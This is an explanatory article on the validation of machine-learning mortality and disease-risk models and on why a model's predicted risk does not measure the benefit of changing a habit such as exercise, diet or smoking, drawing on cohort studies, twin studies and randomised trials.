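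The registers had no data on smoking, alcohol or body mass index, so the researchers entered all three as missing. This may explain some of the lost accuracy. The Danish result is therefore no evidence that the model's weights for these factors hold outside UK Biobank, and an app would need those weights to give lifestyle advice.

Nobody in UK Biobank died before enrolling, so the recorded death rate jumps from zero at the visit where participants reported their smoking and drinking. A model could mistake the jump for an effect of their answers. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the entries for smoking, alcohol and body mass index in Delphi-2M's training data to random dates, from 20 years before the visit to 40 years after it. They acknowledge that this probably weakened the true associations. A user who changed "smoker" to "never smoked" in Delphi-2M would probably see too small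 a difference in predicted risk.

### Why predicting death looks so easy

Delphi-2M's AUC of 0.97 for death as the next event depends heavily on people who are already very ill. Age can't explain the high AUC, because the comparison was within five-year age bands. The model updates its forecast after every diagnosis, sometimes sharply. In one participant's record, pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold, which makes it easy to rank that person's risk above that of others the same age.

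The model's inputs exclude diagnoses dated the same day as the event it predicts. This should keep out conditions recorded only on a death certificate, which could otherwise leak into the inputs through UK Biobank's linked data. A terminal diagnosis made a week earlier is still included. That is legitimate information, but it does not help with a forecast made ten years ahead.

Delphi-2M also learned from gaps in the data. UK Biobank does not have hospital, GP and self-reported records for every participant and period. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people whose history included another hospital record. For sepsis, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, it was eight times higher. Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are in worse health, but Shmatko and colleagues concluded that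 part of it reflects which records were available.

Held-out participants have the same gaps in their hospital records, so learning them improves a model's score on a random split. In a health system with complete records, the same model could underestimate risk for people with no hospital history. This error may barely change an AUC averaged over hundreds of diseases.

### Mortality models tested on later recruits

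IMPACT is a machine-learning model built to predict death from any cause. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, used a large US health survey with 47,261 participants and 151 inputs. They fitted gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. They trained the model on people surveyed from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on those surveyed from 2009 to 2014. The table gives AUCs for a version with only 20 inputs.

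| Forecast | Random split | Later recruits |
|---|---|---|
| One year, age 18 and over | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five years, age 18 and over | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Five years, men aged 40 to 70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Five years, women aged 40 to 70 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Five years, age 65 and over | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The average loss looks small, but it was larger for men aged 40 to 70. The older UK Biobank score by Ganna and Ingelsson had an AUC of 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women in that age range. IMPACT was clearly ahead on a random split, and on later recruits its lead almost disappeared. (The comparison is rough, because the two scores were tested on different populations.)

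Follow-up was also short for the later recruits. The death records ended in December 2015, so only people surveyed by the end of 2010 could be followed for five years. Anyone surveyed after that could be recorded as dying within five years, but not as surviving that long. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.89 for ten-year mortality in later recruits. If this refers to people surveyed from 2009 onwards, it can't be based on ten years of observation, because nobody in that group was followed for more than seven.

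Qiu and colleagues then fitted a new model to data from UK Biobank, which had recorded 51 of the same inputs. Of the new model's 20 most important inputs, 14 were also among the American model's top 20. This overlap supports the associations but does not test the American model's forecasts. They also applied the American model directly to UK Biobank and reported that it generalised well. They still called for more external tests, because UK Biobank's participants have a narrower age range and a different death rate.

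They measured performance with the AUC, which does not measure the calibration of forecasts such as the 61% five-year risk of death that the model gave one participant.

In *What factors preventing the older adults in China from living longer*, Xiao, Bi and Chen (2024) used a national longevity survey to train and test a model. The training data were answers from 2008 and deaths up to the 2011/12 survey, and the test data were answers from 2014 and deaths up to the 2018 survey. The two periods were separate, although the paper's labels for the training and test groups, "2008–2018" and "2014–2018", suggest that they overlap.

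The survey re-interviews surviving participants, so someone who answered in 2008 and was still alive in 2014 could appear in both groups. The researchers do not state whether they removed such people. The model is unlikely to have identified individuals from its 16 broad inputs, but some of the people it was tested on may have been included in the earlier data and already known to have survived until 2014.

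The AUC of the chosen model, another version of boosted trees, rose from 0.788 in cross-validation to 0.806 in the later group. Logistic regression did just as well, at 0.786 and 0.807. The researchers took the result as evidence that their model generalises. But the share of deaths that the model flagged in advance fell from 60% to 53%. Based on the published figures, about 40% of the training group and 38% of the later group died, while the model flagged about 35% of the training group and 27% of the later group. This suggests that it underestimated the later group's risk, even though it ranked its members slightly better by risk. One possible reason is that the training group was followed for three to four years and the later group for about four.

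### Deep learning and standard equations under the same test

Separate studies make it hard to tell whether complex models lose more accuracy over time than simple ones. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) ran the same tests on both, using English health records from 1985 to 2015. The outcomes were heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years, not death from all causes.

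The team's deep-learning model, BEHRT, is a transformer that reads a patient's whole record in order, including diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. They compared it with Cox models and random forests, both using the inputs of three established risk scores, the best of which was QRISK3. They refitted all the models on the same patients. For the regional test, they trained the models on patients from most of England and tested them on patients from three northern regions.

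| Outcome | BEHRT, random split | BEHRT, northern regions | QRISK3, random split | QRISK3, northern regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.883 |
| Stroke | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 | 0.929 | 0.838 | 0.830 |

Every model lost accuracy. BEHRT lost about three times as much as the others, but it remained the best. The random forests did about as well as the Cox models, so most of BEHRT's advantage probably came from using the full record.

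BEHRT's advantage over QRISK3 is large enough to warrant a check for leakage. For heart failure, average precision, which is higher when fewer of the people a model flags stay well, was 0.27 for QRISK3 and 0.80 for BEHRT. A leak in records throughout England would also have helped BEHRT in the northern regions, so the results there can't rule one out.

Li and colleagues trained the models on patients with baselines up to 2000 and tested them on each year from 2000 to 2010. The AUC fell in later test years, and calibration worsened, most of all for heart failure, whose incidence had changed substantially. The patients' characteristics had changed little apart from blood pressure and smoking, so the researchers suspected that the links between risk factors and disease had also changed.

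To imitate real use more closely, they then trained a model on baselines before 2000, left five years for the outcomes to occur, and tested it on patients from 2005 to 2006. They repeated this with the dates moved forward a year at a time. With these updates, the AUC stayed within 2% across the test years, but calibration hardly improved. The training data still went back to 1985, so old disease rates may have dominated them. Temporal recalibration is meant to correct this kind of error.

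The risks in all of these calibration results are too high for the general population because Li and colleagues left out everyone whose records ended within five years without the disease. Dropping these censored records reduced the heart-failure group from about 3 million people to 955,000. The comparison between models is still fair.

### PREVENT and SCORE2 in 62 studies

The widest recent test covers two sets of regression equations for cardiovascular disease, the American PREVENT equations and SCORE2, their European counterpart for people aged 40 and over. In *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*, Neuen, Major and colleagues (2026) applied them to 44 observational cohorts and 18 randomised trials. The PREVENT analysis covered 6.4 million people, of whom 293,737 had a cardiovascular event, and the SCORE2 analysis covered 5.4 million.

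Both had similar discrimination and calibration, which were generally good in North America, Europe, Asia and the multi-region trials. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than any machine-learning mortality model in this section has, because it comes from so many health systems. But because mean follow-up was 5.1 years, much of the test covers only the first half of a ten-year forecast. The team also calculated factors that scale PREVENT to horizons of one to nine years, mainly for research and for choosing trial participants.

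Good average calibration can also hide the difference between people who start treatment and people who don't, as it did among the Californian statin users. The randomised trials do not resolve this, because Neuen and colleagues used them to check whether the equations predicted who would have an event. They did not measure whether patients did better when doctors acted on the score.

### What a model can pass without knowing

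A model can pass all these tests even if reverse causation explains the associations it relies on. If inactive people in a cohort die at twice the rate of active people, a model that predicts double the risk for them will be accurate for later recruits whether inactivity harms them or illness has made them inactive. If illness is the explanation, the model will also be accurate in Denmark as long as illness makes people inactive there too. But persuading people to exercise would prevent the extra deaths only if inactivity causes them.

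IMPACT's second most important input was red cell distribution width, a measure of how much a person's red blood cells vary in size. Higher values went with a higher risk of death in both the American survey and UK Biobank, but being a dependable predictor in two countries does not make it a target for treatment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that explanations of individual scores can help users adjust their lifestyle, although they warn that the relationships in their model cannot be claimed to be causal.

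Delphi-2M's evaluation looks the most like a test of advice. Its simulations from age 60 reproduced the differences in later disease between people with different smoking habits, drinking habits and body weights. But the simulated non-smokers represent people who did not smoke, with the income, schooling and other habits typical of them, rather than smokers who quit. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating such patterns as causal relationships that someone could use to change their future health.

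## Why a lower predicted risk is not the benefit of changing a habit

An app can show perfectly calibrated forecasts both before and after a user changes an answer, and the difference between them can still be a useless measure of what the user would gain by changing the habit.

### Two kinds of risk

Statisticians keep the two ideas apart with a short notation. Y is 1 if a person dies within the prediction horizon and 0 if they survive. X stands for the model's inputs, such as age, smoking and exercise. Then

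E[Y | X] = the average of Y among people with inputs X

which is the share of such people who die. Every mortality model described so far estimates this quantity, and validation tests check it.

For an action a, such as exercising most days for the next ten years, Y(a) is what would happen to a person who took that action. Then

E[Y(a) | X] = the average of Y if everyone with inputs X took action a

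An estimate of this second quantity is called a prediction under intervention. The benefit of exercise is the difference between the quantity's value if a person stays inactive and its value if they exercise.

A cohort study can check predicted risks by counting deaths, but it can't check the benefit of changing a habit as directly, because it can't observe the same person both with and without the change. If a man exercised from 2006 to 2016 and survived, the study can't show what would have happened to him if he hadn't exercised.

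A "what if I exercised?" slider on an ordinary model changes the exercise entry in X and recalculates E[Y | X]. The new figure estimates the death rate of people who shared the user's other inputs but were already exercising when they joined the cohort. It equals the user's risk after taking up exercise only if active and inactive people with the same other inputs would have died at the same rate had they all exercised the same amount.

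### A nine-point gain that does not exist

Suppose 20% of a cohort's 10,000 members have a trait that the study did not record. Of the people with the trait, 80% are inactive and 40% die within ten years. Of the people without it, 40% are inactive and 5% die within ten years. Activity has no effect on anyone's survival.

| | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 640 deaths among 1,600 people | 160 deaths among 400 people |
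| Without the trait | 160 deaths among 3,200 people | 240 deaths among 4,800 people |
| Everyone | 800 deaths among 4,800 people (16.7%) | 400 deaths among 5,200 people (7.7%) |

A model with activity as its input correctly predicts a 16.7% risk of death for inactive people and 7.7% for active people, so an inactive user who moves the slider to active sees the predicted risk fall by nine percentage points. But if all 4,800 inactive people took up exercise, 800 of them would still die. One in three of them has the trait, compared with one in 13 active people, and exercise doesn't remove it. In potential-outcome notation, E[Y | active] is 7.7%, while E[Y(active) | inactive] is still 16.7%.

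A larger cohort would give the same two percentages more precisely, and a neural network would reproduce them as faithfully as a Cox model. Recording the trait would help, because the model would then estimate a 40% risk for people with it and a 5% risk for people without it, whether or not they exercise, and the slider would show no gain from exercising. But the developer can see only the bottom row of the table, which would look the same if exercise really did halve the risk.

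A slider can also show too small a gain. Exercise tends to lower body weight and resting heart rate. If those are also inputs to the model, moving the exercise slider doesn't change them, so the result leaves out any benefit that comes through them.

### Where the difference comes from

An undiagnosed illness can both change a person's habits and raise their risk of death, so a model may predict a benefit from changing a habit that the change would not bring. This is called reverse causation, and it can also make a healthy choice look dangerous. Some people stop drinking because a doctor has found liver disease, so a model may give non-drinkers a higher risk than light drinkers. A tool that uses the model to show how risk varies with alcohol intake would then show a non-drinker a lower risk if they started drinking.

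Poverty, a gene or heavy smoking could make people both less active and more likely to die. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the habit and the risk of death. *Physical activity in adulthood* (Karvinen, Waller and colleagues, 2015) found that, in a large group of Finnish twins, people who stayed in physically active work had a death rate 15% higher than people who stayed in sedentary work. The difference shrank after adjustment for education, smoking and other factors. A slider based on the unadjusted figure would show builders a lower risk if they moved to a desk job, though part of that difference seems to come from these other factors.

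How much it helps to exclude early deaths depends on the trait. The next table uses the same cohort of 10,000 but leaves out everyone who died in the first two years. In one version, the trait is a fast-growing cancer, and 90% of the deaths it causes occur in those two years. In the other, the trait is poverty, and the deaths it causes are spread evenly over the ten years. Deaths among people without the trait are also spread evenly.

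| | Risk if inactive | Risk if active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths included | 16.7% | 7.7% | 9.0 points |
| First two years excluded, trait is a fast cancer | 4.6% | 4.2% | 0.4 points |
| First two years excluded, trait is poverty | 13.8% | 6.3% | 7.5 points |

Excluding early deaths removes nearly all of the false gain when a fast illness caused it, but very little when the cause is a lasting difference between people. It removes only part of the false gain from slow illnesses such as heart failure or lung disease, which can limit exercise for many years before death. The hazard ratio of about 0.9 for exercise that remained after Strain and colleagues' exclusions could reflect a real effect, confounding or slow illness, and a longer exclusion period can't show which.

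### What SHAP values explain

Complex models are hard to interpret, so developers often add SHAP values, which divide a single forecast among the model's inputs. The method starts from the model's average forecast and adds the person's data one input at a time. How much each input changes the forecast depends on the order, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order.

Suppose the average forecast is 10%, and a user who smokes and does not exercise gets 20%. If the model uses only her smoking and averages over the exercise habits in the data, her forecast is 16%. If it uses only her inactivity, her forecast is 12%. When smoking is added first, it accounts for 6 points and inactivity for the other 4. When inactivity is added first, it accounts for 2 points and smoking for 8. Averaged over the two orders, smoking accounts for 7 points and inactivity for 3, which add up to the 10-point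 difference between her forecast and the average.

In the cohort of 10,000, the average predicted risk is 12% and the model predicts 16.7% for an inactive person, so that person's SHAP value for activity is +4.7 points. This value correctly explains why the prediction is above average, but inactivity caused no deaths in the cohort. An app that told inactive users their inactivity was "adding 4.7 points to your risk" would mislead all of them.

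The same person's SHAP values also change when the model changes. The two versions of C-Score, which weight drinking and smoking differently, would produce different SHAP values. Adding an input can have the same effect. If a model includes a blood protein that smoking raises, it may attribute most of the smoking-related risk to the protein, and smoking's SHAP value will shrink even though cigarettes are just as harmful.

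In *Associations Between Dietary Habits and Accelerated Aging*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to interpret a model that links dietary scores to accelerated ageing. The study was cross-sectional, measuring diet and ageing at the same time, so its data can't establish whether poor diet came before the faster ageing or whether frailty changed what people ate. SHAP values add no information about that order. Shmatko and colleagues gave a similar warning about reading Delphi-2M's patterns as causes.

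### A diet built from predictions

The research behind the MYTH ("Machine-learning YouTHful") Diet goes from prediction to advice more directly than most. In *A machine learning-derived dietary pattern for aging*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 191,689 UK Biobank participants to identify 18 food groups linked to deaths from ageing-related causes. They then used gradient-boosted trees to rank the foods by importance and built a ten-component score from 0 to 10.

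The quarter of participants with the highest scores had a hazard ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.84) compared with the quarter with the lowest. In an external cohort, the hazard ratio was 0.68 (0.58 to 0.80). *A machine-learning diet score identifies eating patterns associated with lower aging-related mortality* (Hannia, 2026) describes that cohort as a US national health survey and reports that the score performed about as well as established diet indices, with no consistent advantage.

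Older diet scores already separate people well by mortality risk. *Healthy dietary patterns, longevity genes, and life expectancy*, one of several recent studies of these scores, examined five of them in 103,649 UK Biobank participants and linked higher values on each to lower mortality. At age 45, life expectancy was 1.9 to 3.0 years longer for men in the top fifth of a score than for men in the bottom fifth, depending on the score. For women, the difference was 1.5 to 2.3 years.

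An app could easily present the MYTH result as a promised benefit. WHOOP's formula converts a hazard ratio of 0.79 to about 2.4 years. But fairly ordinary confounding could produce the whole association. Suppose a trait triples the death rate, and 25% of the people with the worst diets have it, compared with 10% of the people with the best. If diet had no effect, the hazard ratio would still be (1 + 2 × 0.10) / (1 + 2 × 0.25), or 0.8. Researchers can't adjust for traits they haven't measured, and they can only partly correct for traits they have measured roughly.

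The external result shows that the association also exists in the United States, but the same confounding could produce it in both countries. Confounding can also affect the ranking of foods by importance. If people with bad teeth avoid raw vegetables and also die earlier, raw vegetables will rank high whether or not they prolong life.

Miao and colleagues describe "the diet's protective effects" and estimate that part of them comes through changes in blood proteins, fats and inflammation. This kind of analysis looks for measurements that differ with diet and also predict death. Early illness could create the same pattern by reducing appetite and raising inflammation, so these measurements are weaker evidence that diet lowers the risk of death than they seem. Eating more healthily may well lengthen life, but this study can't establish by how much.

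### Fit young men and fatal accidents

One way to detect confounding is to look at an outcome that the habit shouldn't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. Ballin, Nordström and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiorespiratory fitness in adolescence and premature mortality*, used one in a study of 1,124,049 Swedish men who took a bicycle fitness test at about 18, when they reported for compulsory military service between 1972 and 1995. Half had records beyond the age of 56, and 64,911 died during follow-up.

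The fittest fifth had a hazard ratio of 0.47 for death from any cause, 0.42 for death from cardiovascular disease and 0.69 for death from cancer, compared with the least fit fifth. These hazard ratios are adjusted for body mass index and for parents' income and education. The hazard ratio for accidental deaths, including car crashes, drownings and homicides, was also 0.47.

Fitness might help a man escape from a burning car, but it is unlikely to halve his risk of being in an accident. The fitter men probably differed in other ways, such as how much they drank or what work they did. When the researchers compared full brothers, who share parents and much of their upbringing, all the associations became weaker, but fitter brothers still had fewer fatal accidents.

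The accident result is evidence of bias, but it doesn't measure the bias for other causes of death. If the bias were the same for every cause, dividing by 0.47 would correct for it. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular disease would become 0.89, which is believable, but the one for cancer would become 1.47, meaning that being fit at 18 raises cancer deaths by almost half, which is implausible. So the bias must vary by cause. The study also covered only men and measured fitness, which depends partly on genes, rather than exercise. In Uppsala University's *The effect of physical fitness on mortality is overestimated* (2025), Ballin cautions against concluding from the results that exercise is ineffective.

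### Twins who exercise different amounts

Twins allow a stricter comparison. Identical twins share their genes and usually their childhood home, so if one exercises and the other doesn't, neither genes nor upbringing can explain a difference in how long they live. Fraternal twins also usually share a childhood home, but on average they share only half of the genes that vary between people.

In *The associations of long-term physical activity in adulthood with later biological ageing*, Kankaanpää, Tolvanen and colleagues (2025) followed 22,750 Finnish twins who had reported their leisure-time activity in up to three surveys (1975, 1981 and 1990). They sorted the twins into four groups, from sedentary to highly active, and counted deaths from 1990 to 2020. In the sedentary group, 38.8% died, compared with 30.8%, 29.0% and 25.4% in the other three groups, from least to most active.

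After the researchers allowed for age and sex, the three active groups had a 16% to 24% lower risk of death than the sedentary group. Allowing for education, smoking and alcohol reduced the difference to at most 9%, and also allowing for body mass index reduced it to at most 7%. The last step may remove some real benefit, because exercise can affect weight. But education, smoking and alcohol had already accounted for most of the difference. Kankaanpää and colleagues point out that it isn't enough to record whether people smoke, since physically active smokers tend to smoke fewer cigarettes than sedentary ones.

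The link was clearer for deaths up to 2011 than for later ones, and the highly active group had a lower risk only in the earlier period. The researchers see this as a sign of reverse causation, although they also suggest that people may have changed their habits. The second explanation deserves weight because the earlier period lasted about 21 years, a long time for a hidden illness to keep someone inactive before killing them.

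The comparisons within pairs are harder to interpret. Among both identical and fraternal pairs, moderately active and active twins had a lower risk of death than their sedentary co-twins. Adjusting for lifestyle shrank the difference but did not eliminate it. When the researchers also excluded pairs in which a twin had reported angina or a heart attack by 1981, only the difference between moderately active and sedentary identical twins remained statistically significant. If genes explained the link, identical pairs should show the smallest difference, so this result doesn't fit a purely genetic explanation.

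In an earlier study of the same cohort, Karvinen and colleagues compared twins who did vigorous exercise over many years with co-twins who did not. Among individuals, vigorous exercise was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.73 after adjustment. The table gives the results within pairs.

| Pairs that differed in vigorous exercise | Fraternal pairs | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In 1975, 1981 and 1990 | 0.58 (134 pairs) | 1.00 (34 pairs) |
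| In 1975 and 1981 | 0.58 (778 pairs) | 0.85 (231 pairs) |

The hazard ratio of 1.00 is based on only 34 pairs of identical twins. Its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with exercise halving the death rate or nearly doubling it. Identical twins seldom differ in how much they exercise over many years, partly because genes influence that too. Kankaanpää and colleagues also cite a Swedish study that did find a difference within twin pairs. The twin data suggest that much of the usual association comes from other differences between active and inactive people. Exercise may still have a modest benefit, but these data can't establish its size.

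### What happens in randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a lifestyle programme or a comparison group. This balances hidden illness, income and genes between the groups on average, so a difference in deaths larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the programme. Trials therefore directly estimate the difference between two values of E[Y(a)], the expected outcome if everyone were assigned to option a.

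Look AHEAD is the longest large trial of this kind with mortality results available here. It recruited 5,145 Americans aged 45 to 76 who had type 2 diabetes and were overweight or obese. Half entered an intensive diet and exercise programme aimed at 7% weight loss, and half received diabetes support and education. *Effects of intensive lifestyle intervention on all-cause mortality in older adults* (Wing, Bray and colleagues, 2022) reported 549 deaths in the programme group and 589 in the comparison group after 16.7 years. The hazard ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.02), so the difference was not statistically significant.

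Houston, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Association of an Intensive Lifestyle Intervention on Mortality*, extended the follow-up to 23 years. By then, 800 people in the intervention group had died, compared with 861 in the control group, and the hazard ratio was 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). This was close to the earlier estimate, but the additional deaths made it precise enough to rule out the possibility of no effect. The benefit was concentrated in Hispanic participants, whose hazard ratio was 0.54, compared with 0.94 for white and 0.96 for African American participants. Differences between subgroups often arise by chance, and the earlier analysis had found no significant effect in any subgroup, so other trials would need to confirm this difference.

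Wing and colleagues also found that members of the programme group who lost at least 10% of their weight in the first year had a hazard ratio of 0.79 relative to the whole comparison group. This comparison is no longer randomized, and people who lose that much weight may be healthier or better organized than those who don't. *Type 2 Diabetes Incidence and Mortality*, a review, describes an American survey in which people with diabetes who tried to lose weight and failed still had lower mortality. Failed dieting is unlikely to have lowered their mortality, so a better explanation is that people who try to lose weight differ in other ways from people who don't.

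The evidence from exercise trials is mostly weaker still. *The effects of exercise on secondary prevention and health-related quality of life* pooled 143 trials with 12,811 people who already had vascular disease. At the end of the programmes, the risk of death was 8% lower with exercise, but the confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 7% higher. At later follow-ups it was 11% and 7% lower, and again neither difference was statistically significant. Observational studies report much larger differences. *Associations Between Exercise Training, Physical Activity, Sedentary Behaviour and Mortality*, which reviewed 48 meta-analyses, gives a hazard ratio of 0.73 for leisure-time activity and 0.44 for steps counted by a device, but rates none of the evidence as convincing. *Efficacy and safety of exercise for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* reviewed studies of people with this heart-muscle disorder.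 The observational studies linked exercise to fewer deaths, but the trials alone found no significant difference.

Trials can miss a real benefit, though, for reasons that have nothing to do with confounding. The first is a shortage of deaths. For an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio at the usual level of significance, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many deaths:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

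A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8, and about 2,800 to detect one of 0.9. The 143 exercise trials recorded 624 deaths in total by the end of their programmes. If 5% of healthy middle-aged people die in ten years, a trial would have to follow about 56,000 of them for ten years to detect a hazard ratio of 0.9.

Many people also don't do what a trial assigns them. Suppose exercise lowers ten-year risk from 10% to 8%. If half of the exercise group gives up immediately and a quarter of the comparison group takes up exercise, the risks in the two groups will be 9% and 9.5%, a difference of half a percentage point instead of two. Something similar may have happened in Generation 100, a Norwegian trial of 1,567 people in their seventies. *Aerobic physical activity, cardiorespiratory fitness, and non-communicable diseases risk in older adults* reports that deaths did not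 differ between the groups after five years, but the comparison group had been advised to follow national guidelines and also exercised a great deal.

The diluted figure is still useful to a health service because it measures the effect of offering people help, and an app's advice is also only an offer. Someone certain to keep exercising needs the undiluted effect, which could be several times larger.

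Most exercise trials are short. In the pooled vascular trials, the median medium-term follow-up was at nine months, while any effect of exercise on heart disease or cancer probably builds up over years. The modest difference in Look AHEAD took 23 years to appear.

An exercise trial can give a clear answer sooner when its participants have a high risk of death. The CHALLENGE trial tested a structured exercise programme in people who had had colon cancer. *Tailored Exercise Strategies and Mortality Among Breast Cancer Survivors* cites the trial's finding that mortality over eight years was 7.1 percentage points lower with the programme than with health education (confidence interval 1.8 to 12.3). This is good evidence that exercise can prevent deaths in such patients, but the figure does not apply to a healthy 45-year-old with an activity tracker.

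### Smoking, and reasons to exercise besides a longer life

Smoking is the habit with the strongest evidence that changing it lowers both the predicted risk of death and the actual risk. Cohort studies had long found that smokers who quit live longer than those who continue. The Lung Health Study randomly assigned almost 6,000 American and Canadian smokers with early lung disease to an intensive quitting programme or to usual care. After about 14 years, the death rate was roughly 15% lower in the programme group, although only about a fifth of that group had quit for good in the first five years.

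Confounding is also less likely to explain the link between smoking and mortality because the association is so large. In the C-Score data, smoking twenty cigarettes a day was associated with about 3.9 times the hazard of death. A trait that triples the death rate could have produced the whole MYTH Diet result, but it could raise smokers' hazard at most threefold, even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did. A trait would have to be much stronger to explain the smoking association, and decades of research have not found one.

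A slider that changes smoking status can still misstate the benefit of quitting. Changing "smoker" to "never smoked" overstates it, because the prediction is then for people who never started, like Delphi-2M's simulated non-smokers. Changing it to "former smoker" makes quitting look less beneficial than it is, because some former smokers quit after falling ill.

Exercise has benefits whether or not it is proven to lengthen life. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a trial of 3,234 American adults with prediabetes, an intensive programme of diet and exercise cut new cases of type 2 diabetes by 58% over three years (*long term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions*, 2025). Pennington Biomedical's *Long-Term Study Finds Lifestyle Intervention Reduces Risk of Multiple Chronic Diseases* (2026) reports that the programme also lowered the risk of several chronic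 conditions over 21 years. *Long-Term Impacts of a Lifestyle Intervention in Older Adults with Diabetes* (Huckfeldt, Semelka and Jakicic, 2024) reports that the Look AHEAD trial improved diabetes control, depression and physical quality of life, and reduced the use and cost of health care.

*The efficacy and safety of exercise for prevention of fall-related injuries* pooled randomised trials in older people and found that exercise reduced injuries from falls by 12% and fractures by 44%, though the confidence interval for fractures was wide (14% to 63%). An app could give a 75-year-old those figures as the expected effect of joining an exercise programme, because the trials measured that effect directly.

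## Models built to say what would happen if a person changed

Prediction under intervention tries to estimate, for example, a particular 55-year-old's risk of dying within ten years with an exercise programme and without it. A trial can show that the programme lowers the death rate by a tenth on average, but it doesn't give those two individual risks.

### A baseline risk and an effect from trials

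The simplest method takes the person's risk from a cohort model and the effect of the change from trials. Suppose a model puts a man's ten-year risk of death at 10%, and trials of some change in habits found a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.8. Because a hazard ratio acts on the cumulative hazard, the formula is

risk with the change = 1 − (1 − baseline risk)^HR

which gives 1 − 0.9^0.8, or 8.1%. The same hazard ratio is worth more to people at higher risk.

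| Ten-year risk without the change | Risk with it | Gain | People who must change to prevent one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 points | 252 |
| 10% | 8.1% | 1.9 points | 52 |
| 30% | 24.8% | 5.2 points | 19 |

So a good forecast still matters. If a badly calibrated model put the man's risk at 20% instead of 10%, the formula would give him a benefit of 3.7 points instead of 1.9. But the model doesn't have to be causal. It can use any input that predicts death, even the number of cars in the household, because the effect of the change is estimated elsewhere. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, similarly argue that the claim that non-causal models may be futile or harmful is overstated, because these models are meant only to estimate a person's probability of an outcome.

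The baseline has to be the risk without the change. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* calls this the natural choice when the benefit of a treatment is a relative reduction in risk. The woman in the earlier statin example had a 10% risk without the drug and 7% with it, but a model trained on people who often started statins predicted 7.9%. Multiplying 7.9% by the drug's relative risk of 0.7 gives 5.5%, a reduction of 2.4 points instead of the real 3.

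*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the source of the effect matters by comparing three ways to estimate a person's risk after a change. The researchers refitted a Cox model of five-year cardiovascular risk using the records of 453,451 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74 whose doctors had assessed their risk of cardiovascular disease. The first method edited the model's input, for example from "current smoker" to "ex-smoker". The other two multiplied the baseline risk by a relative risk, taken either from published reviews or from the cohort itself.

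| Change | Median five-year risk before | Median risk after, depending on method |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers quit | 3.9% | 2.5% to 2.8% |
| People with high blood pressure lower it | 4.9% | 3.2% to 4.5% |
| People with high cholesterol lower it | 3.1% | 2.2% to 2.8% |

Editing the input gave the largest estimated benefit for smoking and cholesterol. For blood pressure, causal methods gave both the smallest and the largest estimates, 0.4 and 1.7 points. The baseline forecast was the same throughout, so the estimates differ only in the size of the effect.

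### Blood pressure drugs and double counting

People who act on advice tend to return for another prediction. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, developed models meant to give consistent predictions from one visit to the next. They fitted the models on half of the records of 2 million women and 2 million men from UK general practices and tested them on the other half. The models are Cox regressions that predict cardiovascular disease within ten years, so they serve here as a proxy for machine-learning models of death from all causes.

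Their running example is Jane, a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 and high cholesterol. An ordinary Cox model gives her a risk of 15.3% if she doesn't take blood pressure drugs and 17.7% if she does. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people they consider at high risk, so the model associates taking them with more heart attacks and strokes. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* warns that a gap like this measures a treatment's effect only if the analysis uses causal inference.

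The Treatment Offset Model replaces the misleading weight with one based on trials, which imply that the drugs multiply the hazard by about 0.72. The developer fixes the drugs' weight at the logarithm of 0.72 and estimates all the others from the data. (Statisticians call a term with a fixed weight an offset.) For people who start or stop the drugs during follow-up, the developer multiplies the hazard by 0.72 only while they are taking them. Jane's risk is now 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them.

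Suppose she starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. If the doctor enters the new reading, her estimated risk on the drugs falls to 11.1%, although the drugs have only had the effect already included in the first forecast. Her estimated risk without the drugs also falls, to 15.0%, even though her blood pressure would probably rise again if she stopped taking them. The drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes mainly by lowering blood pressure. The model's fixed weight for the drugs already includes that benefit, so entering the lower reading counts it twice.

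The same thing happens in the simple formula. A hazard ratio of 0.8 lowers the forecast for the man with a 10% risk to 8.1%. If he then enters a lower blood pressure that cuts the hazard by another fifth, his forecast becomes 1 − 0.9^(0.8 × 0.8), or about 6.5%.

The Unexposed Mediator Model removes the double counting. A mediator, here blood pressure, is something that a treatment changes and that in turn changes the risk. At every visit, the model uses the person's blood pressure from before treatment, so Jane's reading stays at 140. At both visits, her estimated risk is 17.5% without the drugs and 13.0% with them.

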